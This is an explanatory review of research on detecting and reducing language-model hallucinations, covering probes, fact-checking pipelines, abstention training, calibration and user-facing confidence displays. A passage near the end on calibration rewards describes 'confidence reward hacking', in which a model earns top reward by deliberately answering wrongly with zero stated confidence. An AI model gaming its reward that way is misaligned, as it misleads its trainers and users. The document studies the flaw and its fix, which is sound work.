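A company can't train a probe on every subject its users will ask about. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well probes transfer from one kind of falsehood to another, also using Llama-3.3-70B. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on, and some transferred well. But one scored about 0.28 on another kind, which means it usually gave true statements higher risk scores than false ones. Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood also failed to detect sycophantic ones, which matters because chatbots readily give in to their users. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

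Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes learn shortcuts. For example, if wrong answers in the training set are longer, a probe can do well by measuring length and then fail on a set where wrong answers aren't longer. To prevent this, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to recognise whether that word was correct. They balanced the examples so that the answer's length or style alone didn't indicate whether the word was correct.

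The detector, trained only on trivia questions, had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure people and things. It beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. However, 0.57 is close to chance (0.5), and readers most need help with the obscure questions.

The gap between these scores and the 0.91 for medical answers has several possible causes. Bhandari and colleagues used models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the medical result, and trained on a single type of short question. Obeso and colleagues found that training only on short answers lowered a probe's AUROC on long ones by about 0.10. Their medical test also used new questions but marked answers the same way as in training, so the probe may have scored higher partly because it had learned what Claude tends to mark as false.

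Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether a model's activations contain the information needed to detect wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that they often don't, citing the poor transfer of probes and errors made with high confidence. Bhandari and colleagues conclude from their results that a signal exists and does transfer. Both can be right, since an AUROC of 0.7 on a new subject shows some information but not enough to identify most errors reliably. Tan and colleagues' results also fit this view. Their probes detected self-consistent errors less well than other errors, but still much better than semantic entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Adding a second model's activations raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93.

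Some published methods have also failed when others retested them. *PARALLAX* found that five kinds of internal detector were close to chance on all its datasets, even with corrected versions of the official code. One of them was the method from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which predicts semantic entropy from a single answer's activations and had looked like a low-compute replacement for repeated sampling. Two other methods, DRIFT and SAPLMA, did much better, averaging about 0.88 on one benchmark across twelve models.

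### Checking each claim against documents

Repeated sampling and probes check the model for signs that its answer may be wrong. Fact-checking programs instead check the answer's claims against evidence, so they can catch an error that the model makes every time. Two well-known examples, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), split a long answer into single claims, find evidence for each one, and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

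Suppose an answer reads, "The museum is in Kingston and opened in May 1987." The program splits it into a claim about the place and a claim about the date, and replaces "the museum" with its name so that each claim makes sense alone. It then searches for evidence on both. If a newspaper report from 1986 describes the opening in Kingston, the program marks the place as supported and the date as false. This is more useful than a risk score for the whole answer because it identifies the false claim and gives the reader a source to open.

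Checking claims this way is slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a language model. Such checks suit researchers measuring error rates, and perhaps medical or legal services that can wait, better than a chatbot that has to reply in seconds. The checks also need a document that settles the question, which excludes most open-ended advice and forecasts, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*.

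The check can also fail in the same ways as the answer. The search may miss the right page or return a planted one, and the program will then confirm a false claim and link to a page as support. Splitting the text can change its meaning, for example by dropping "according to critics". The judge is also a language model, and it makes mistakes even when it has the right evidence.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured one such mistake. They collected 900 answers from three small models to questions with short reference answers. A person then marked 401 as wrong and 499 as right, looking things up where necessary. The researchers gave the answers and the references to several judging models with different instructions. One instruction treated anything that the reference didn't support as a hallucination. Another told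 the judge to flag only contradictions and false claims. Adding up the errors for the two strongest judges gives these results:

| Judge | What it had to flag | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Anything unsupported | 381 (76%) | 4 (1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Only false claims | 76 (15%) | 47 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anything unsupported | 84 (17%) | 43 (11%) |
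| Claude Opus 4.7 | Only false claims | 54 (11%) | 58 (14%) |

If the reference is "1986" and the answer is "11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death", the extra details are true but missing from the reference. GPT-5.4 applied the first instruction more literally than Claude did and flagged three-quarters of the right answers, largely for details of this kind. The instruction would work for testing whether an answer is grounded in its sources, but it is a poor test of whether the answer is true.

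Even with the better instruction, both judges flagged more than a tenth of the right answers. Human judgement isn't perfect either. A second person who marked 300 of the answers agreed strongly, but not completely, with the first.

Mistakes in marking answers also affect the scores of other detectors, because researchers often use a model to decide which answers are wrong. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this. Obeso and colleagues used Claude, and checked its marking by inserting known errors into Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Small differences in AUROC between detectors therefore mean little, since they may come from the marking.

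### False alarms when most answers are right

Suppose a product gives 1,000 answers and 9% are wrong, the rate Oumi found for Google's AI Overviews in February 2026. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the right ones. This detector would be somewhat better than the probe on long answers and worse than the probe on short trivia.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
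|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Right answers | 91 | 819 | 910 |
| Total | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |

Only 72 of the 163 flagged answers, or about 44%, are actually wrong. Right answers are about ten times as common as wrong ones, so mistakenly flagging a tenth of them produces more false alarms than errors caught. The detector is still useful because only 18 of the 837 unflagged answers are wrong, or about 2%, compared with 9% of all answers.

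In general, the share of alarms that are right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, and f the share of right answers that it flags. For three-quarters of the alarms to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 10% to about 2.6% without any loss in d. Pawar and colleagues found that how many errors detectors caught at such low false-alarm rates varied greatly between datasets, so a company would have to test this on its own users' questions.

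The company also has to decide what to do with flagged answers. If the product withholds them all, users avoid 72 wrong answers but lose 91 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (91/72). The balance of harm and good depends on the subject, so using the same threshold for every subject makes little sense. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to withhold Llama's answers to SimpleQA questions, they lost about half of the right answers in exchange for a meaningful reduction in hallucinations.

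Putting a warning beside each flagged answer keeps the correct answers available, but more than half of the warnings would be mistaken. Users who check a few flagged answers and find nothing wrong may start to ignore the warnings. They may also assume that any answer without a warning is correct, although 18 wrong answers would have none. With a detector based on disagreement, those 18 would include most of the errors that the model makes consistently.

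Long answers make warnings harder to use. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of correct names and dates, and its false alarms are independent, an answer with 20 correct items has an 88% chance of containing at least one false alarm. A product could highlight only the doubtful items, but readers would still see many correct facts highlighted.

The best use of a detector that takes little compute may be to choose which answers get a more intensive check. In the example, the company would run a claim-by-claim check on 163 answers instead of 1,000. If that check also catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it confirms about 58 of the 72 errors and wrongly flags about nine right answers. About 86% of the final alarms are then correct. However, the two checks together catch only 64% of all the errors, compared with 80% for the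 first alone. The calculation depends on the second check using different evidence, since sampling the same model another ten times would mostly repeat the first result.

Detecting wrong answers gets harder as models improve. If only 2% of answers were wrong and the detector performed the same, it would flag 114 of every 1,000 answers, but only 16 of those, about one in seven, would be wrong. The detector might also perform worse, because if self-consistent errors persist while others disappear, the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

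## Training models to say they do not know

A detector evaluates an answer that the model has already written. Developers can also train the model to decline questions that it would probably get wrong. Ordinary grading doesn't encourage this, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding to each test question an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a target, t, such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

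### When answering pays

If q is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only when q, the chance of being right, is greater than the target t.

At a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. With that penalty, answering would pay whenever the chance of being right was above two-thirds, so a model could profit from a 70% guess.)

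How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does L units of harm and a right one does G units of good, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above L/(L + G). For a pub quiz, where the harm and good might be equal, this threshold is 50%. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%.

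Some exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, as India's engineering entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark questions to state the confidence target. Otherwise, which model is best depends on an unannounced penalty, with larger penalties favoring more cautious models. If questions state the target, a single model can adjust to it and do best at every level. Testers can check this by raising the target and seeing whether the remaining answers are accurate enough to meet it.

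### From a scoring rule to a training reward

In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more probable. If the reward follows the confidence-target rule, "I don't know" gets an above-average reward when most of the other answers are wrong. Over thousands of questions, the model should learn to abstain on the kind it usually gets wrong.

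A fixed penalty teaches a model only one level of caution. To train a model to adjust its caution, researchers vary the confidence target during training and state it in the prompt. In an earlier attempt, this failed, and the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to a step in a popular training algorithm that divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation.

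Suppose a model answers wrongly in four of eight tries and abstains in the other four. A wrong answer scores −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%, and an abstention scores 0 at both. But after the algorithm subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, wrong answers have −1 and abstentions +1 at both targets, so the model can't learn from the larger penalty.

He and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, removed the division. Without it, a few strict questions can dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target nears 100%. They therefore shrank all three rewards at high targets, and shrank them more as training went on. Multiplying all three by the same number doesn't change when answering is the better choice.

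Two Qwen3 models were trained on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical, and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target.

The results varied widely between subjects. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the larger model got only 27% right when it had to answer every question, but its accuracy met every target once it could abstain. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, its accuracy was on average 37 percentage points below the target, and it would have scored better by declining every question. He and colleagues point out that errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing knowledge. That explains why the model had few right answers, but not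 why it kept giving wrong ones. This training therefore worked worst on questions about obscure facts, which are the most likely to produce hallucinations.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and hide its doubtful answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and targets of 65% and 85%.

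Their basic filter prompts the model to judge whether its proposed answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True". It uses 500 questions with known answers to convert this probability into an estimated chance that the answer is right, and shows the answer only if the estimate is above the target. A second filter, the learned selector, works the same way but uses a copy of the model that the researchers trained to judge answers, using 8,000 marked ones.

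The table shows the results per 100 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, averaged over the two targets.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the target | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Basic filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The selector gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions than the basic filter, and no more wrong ones. It answered 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the basic filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% target, where the basic filter let through answers to only two of 2,000 questions.

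The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues trained four versions three times each, and the differences between versions changed direction from one run to the next. They used only 504 training questions, so the results are weak evidence against the method. They also identify another way the target can stop affecting training. Under their scoring, if all eight tries at a question are answers, a stricter target lowers all eight rewards equally, so the differences between them stay the same. The model can learn from the target only when some of its tries are abstentions.

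The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, although it still beat the basic filter on average. Automatic marking counted 43% of the answers it let through as wrong and gave it a score below zero, which is what a system that always abstains would get. The marking was too strict, since a review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 right answers that had been marked wrong. After corrections, the selector's score was still slightly below zero, but too uncertain to show whether it was better or worse than always abstaining. The researchers had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA alone, so its estimates may not have suited the new questions.

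### Asking for abstention in the prompt

Users of a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model that it will earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for abstaining. They also give it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence," and ask it to state its confidence. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence, because at 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

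The researchers used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure subjects. Each time the model abstained, they made it guess anyway, which showed how many right answers it had withheld.

| Model and prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 97.0% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
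| GPT-5 mini, full prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, question only | 96.3% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, full prompt | 44.7% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

When simply asked to admit ignorance, Llama abstained on almost every question, and GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers. With the full prompt, both models kept about four-fifths of their right answers. For GPT-5 mini, however, ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number gave a slightly lower error rate (32.3%) than the full prompt.

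The models also don't seem to calculate whether answering would raise their expected score. In a version of the prompt without the principles, when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have given only answers it was at least 99% sure of, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. When an abstention earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, it should have stopped answering altogether, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

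### Following a target or just abstaining more

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on twelve open models (four small models at three training stages each). The prompts used the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' rule, which gives t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a target of 75%, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average and an abstention earns 0.75, so abstaining is still the best decision.

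Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate at the 75% target from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the stricter target also made the models abstain slightly less.

A model that follows the target shouldn't decline a question when the target is 50% and then answer it when the target is 90%, unless the prompt has changed its estimate of being right. One model did this on 40% of the questions. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 1 means following the target exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Poor estimates of their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain why the models fail to follow the target.

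These were small models, and larger ones may do better. Moon notes that the four leading models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the target rose, though at targets of 75% and 90% all four scored below a system that always abstains.

Training can also produce caution that breaks easily. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3, with targets of 50% and 90%. At 30%, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%. If a company tested such a model with one prompt, its users could get very different results with another.

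An external filter can't make such reversals, because raising its threshold can only remove answers. But its estimates have to suit the questions it is used on. When Moon calibrated a filter on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a target of 75%, the filter let through so many wrong answers that abstaining on every question would have scored better.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence differs from results. Testers sort answers into groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

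ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The ECE is 10.5 percentage points. At a target of 75%, this model would correctly withhold the answers in the first group but wrongly give those in the second, only 70% of which are right. With the full prompt from Zong and colleagues, the ECE of stated confidence was about 10 points for GPT-5 mini, 33 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 45 for Llama 3 8B. A low ECE is not enough, since a model that stated 73% confidence in all 100 answers in the example would have an ECE of zero.

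Post-training can damage calibration because the usual rewards ignore it. If a right answer earns 1 point whether the model is 60% or 99% confident, the reward does not discourage the higher confidence. Moon compared models before and after training on preferences between answers. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

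Temperature scaling can reverse much of this damage. Developers divide the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, choosing the constant that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions. A constant above 1 makes every probability less extreme without changing which option ranks highest. After this correction, the models' calibration errors before and after preference training differed by no more than 1.5 points. The training had evidently exaggerated the probabilities without destroying much of the information in them.

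### Internal and stated confidence

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Its stated confidence is what it writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90% sure". The model generates that statement token by token, like any other text, so the two can differ.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested which of the two kinds of confidence predicts abstention. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and measured both kinds in GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They then asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option.

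Low internal confidence strongly predicted abstention. Stated confidence also helped predict it, though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The activations just before the answer contained more information than either measure.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by computing the average difference between Gemma's activations on questions it was confident about and those on questions it was less sure of. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made Gemma abstain less, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more. Models already use some measure of confidence when they abstain, and training can build on it. But they use it imprecisely. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%, even though a random choice among the four options would be right 25% of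 the time.

Developers can also train the confidence a model states, but a badly designed reward can teach the model to give wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. Suppose the reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 60%, which earns −0.24 on average. If it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states 0%, it earns 0, the highest possible reward.

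Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this. The honest 60% answer then earns 0.36 on average, and the deliberate error still earns 0. Tan and colleagues prove that this reward and the confidence-target rule belong to the same family. Averaging a rescaled version of the rule over all targets from 0 to 100% gives half of this reward. A developer can therefore use closely related rewards to train a model either to state its confidence or to obey a target. Stated confidence may be coarser than responses to targets, though. A model that He and colleagues tested gave its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, while their own model responded to targets one percentage point apart.

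### What abstention costs

Every abstention may withhold a right answer. If the averages He and colleagues report for their smaller model apply to all the questions together, the model gave about 55 right and 26 wrong answers per hundred questions at a target of 10%, and about 41 right and 10 wrong at 90%. The stricter target avoided about 16 wrong answers but lost about 14 right ones, which is a good tradeoff for medical questions but a doubtful one for a quiz. An abstention also leaves the user to search elsewhere, and if this is a serious burden, the best target is somewhat lower than the formula suggests.

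Rankings can discourage developers from training models to say they do not know, even when doing so would prevent many wrong answers and lose few correct ones. GPT-5-mini, for instance, gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it lower.

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues pointed out on OpenAI's website that, under the company's published rules, it is better for a model to express uncertainty than to confidently give information that may be wrong. AA-Omniscience partly provides the grading they want by deducting a point for each wrong answer, but its fixed penalty represents only one level of caution.

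Leading models still differ widely in how often they decline to answer, as the AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon showed. Companies may face commercial pressure to make their models decline less often, because a user who often reads "I don't know" can switch to a chatbot that always answers and may not notice which of its answers are false.

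## Displays and tools that help people check

Even a model that often abstains gives some wrong answers, so readers still have to decide which answers to check. A company can help them by showing something beside each answer. The table compares six options.

| Display | What the reader has to do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| General warning, such as "AI can make mistakes" | Choose which answers to check and find the evidence | It looks the same beside right and wrong answers |
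| Statement of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but…" or "85% confidence" | Judge whether that is sure enough for the purpose | The confidence may be badly calibrated, or the reader may misunderstand what it measures |
| Links | Open a page and find the relevant part | They make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens them |
| Supporting passage | Compare a few sentences with the answer | It may lack context or come from an unreliable page |
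| Second model's verdict | Decide whether to believe it | It can defend a wrong answer persuasively |
| Required pause or check | Wait or click before continuing | A reader can click without thinking and feel that they have checked |

### Warning icons and verification buttons

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a warning and two kinds of button on false health answers. The 477 participants were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list, received false information and rated its credibility. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

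The study varied the chatbot's style (more or less conversational) and the help participants had in verifying its answers. Some participants had no way to verify an answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, which was optional for some and compulsory for others. The two styles and four verification conditions made eight groups, with about 60 people in each if the groups were equal in size.

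People believed the conversational chatbot more, even when its claims were absurd. Liao and Sundar think this is because a conversational style suppresses the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. Similarly, in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed more often with a wrong chatbot when its style was warm.

The warning icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a verification button, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State's news report on the study. Nearly half of those who had the button used it.

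The comparison between people who clicked the optional button and people who didn't is weak evidence that clicking lowers trust. Chance decided who got the button, but the participants decided whether to click it. Suppose that half of them are sceptics, who would rate the answer 2 out of 7 for credibility, and the rest would rate it 6. If only the sceptics click, the people who clicked will trust the answer four points less, even if the check changed nobody's mind. (These numbers are invented.)

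A fairer comparison is between everyone who had the optional button, including those who ignored it, and everyone who had no button. In the invented example, both groups would average 4, correctly showing that the button did nothing. Comparing the compulsory button with no button is also fairer, because sceptics can't select themselves into the group that clicks. Lower trust in the compulsory group would be good evidence that the check itself works.

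All the answers in this experiment were also false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people distrust every answer would have done just as well, but it would do harm in a product whose answers are right nine times in ten.

General warnings did no better in a larger experiment on political questions. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany answers about the 2024 European elections. They varied the answers' topic, accuracy, cited sources and warnings, and asked participants about verifying them. People mostly chose to verify answers they already doubted. Neither warnings nor sources made them significantly more likely to choose to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely to.

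### Worded uncertainty and confidence labels

A statement of uncertainty can pick out the answers most likely to be wrong, which a general warning can't do. In the best-known early test, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in impersonal terms ("It's not clear, but…").

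| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The 58.4% is how often people without the AI happened to reach the same answer. First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, nearly to the level of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

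The hedges seem to have made people more careful about the system as a whole. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so they can't have helped by pointing to the errors. In the first-person group, people were right about as often on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). The extra care was useful when half of the system's answers were wrong, but it would help less with a more accurate system.

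A newer and much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. The researchers, several of whom did the work at Meta, showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and answer about the care of a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were badly wrong, including one that gave the starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on their group, participants saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent label in a chat bubble, source icons with or without a sentence about confidence, or nothing extra.

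People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62, although the confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was right. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the marked confidence affected ratings as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect.

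The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. The drop was larger when the wrong answer had been labeled high confidence. Each person saw only one answer, so nobody could learn from experience whether the labels were reliable. Someone who used a chatbot with well-calibrated labels for months might pay more attention to them.

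Even a calibrated percentage can mislead people who don't know what it measures. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought a high figure meant the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The researchers suggest explaining what the score represents. A line such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this one are right" would rule out some of these readings.

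Products can also highlight the doubtful words in an answer, as one of the interviewees proposed. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways to improve people's reliance on language models, and highlighting was the only one that participants rated significantly lower than ordinary answers in every category. Highlighting may have made them so uncertain that they turned against the model's advice in general. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

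### Links and explanations

Links let readers check whether an answer is right, if the pages are good and readers open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, Theta. Every participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without links and explanations. The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

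| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When the screen showed only an answer, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a display should. Explanations raised agreement with both. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer that had links undid most of the drop in agreement.

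Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and people agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Explanations from a more polished model would contain fewer contradictions for readers to notice.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. This comparison has the same weakness as the Penn State comparison between people who did and didn't click the optional button. The figures in the table are stronger evidence because the researchers decided which answers came with links.

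The links were real and mostly relevant, which isn't guaranteed in many products. But when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, the links raised people's average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong.

### Documents, passages and a model's verdict

Showing the supporting passage saves the reader from searching a whole page. In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared this with showing the full document or a model's explanation. They recruited 162 members of the American public, 54 for each condition, to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it had found, and about 30% were wrong.

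The first group had the whole article as a PDF. The second saw only the three paragraphs that BM25, the word-matching formula, ranked most relevant to the answer. The third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full document | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
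| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Showing people passages cut the time they took by more than a quarter, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people shown explanations accepted far too many of the AI's answers, only about 70% of which were right. They also trusted the AI more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the document group and 4.3 in the passage group.

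The last two rows of the table follow from the two above them, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers accepted is

(answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) / 0.6

The explanation group missed about 60% of the errors ((0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6 ≈ 0.6), while the passage group missed about 20%. The explanation group's overall accuracy looks respectable only because it rejected hardly any right answers.

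The instructions to the model probably made its explanations worse. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes argued against a wrong answer. A model asked for an impartial verdict might mislead fewer people. The result applies more directly to a chatbot that explains its own answer. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case both for and against.

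Passages also have limits. When answers were lists or summaries, accuracy was highest with the full document, although the difference from passages could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may support every item in a list without showing that others are missing. The passages in this experiment always came from the right article, but a search engine may take them from a planted page.

The best display also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose 9% of answers were wrong and people behaved as they did here. Out of every 100 answers, people shown passages would accept about two wrong ones and reject 14 right ones, while people shown explanations would accept about five wrong ones and reject two right ones. Passages would then be better only if believing a false answer did more than about 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. People might reject fewer answers if they knew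 errors were rare, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What people do in real conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the users' next messages, from two collections of ordinary, non-experimental chatbot use that run to 2025. A language model sorted the messages by whether the user accepted the answer, asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed it. When the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of the messages questioned or disputed it.

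That figure is much higher than the 1% of visits in which people clicked a link in a Google summary, but it measures something different. It leaves out people who ended the conversation after the answer, and it includes those who merely asked "Are you sure?" It also misses anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere without mentioning it.

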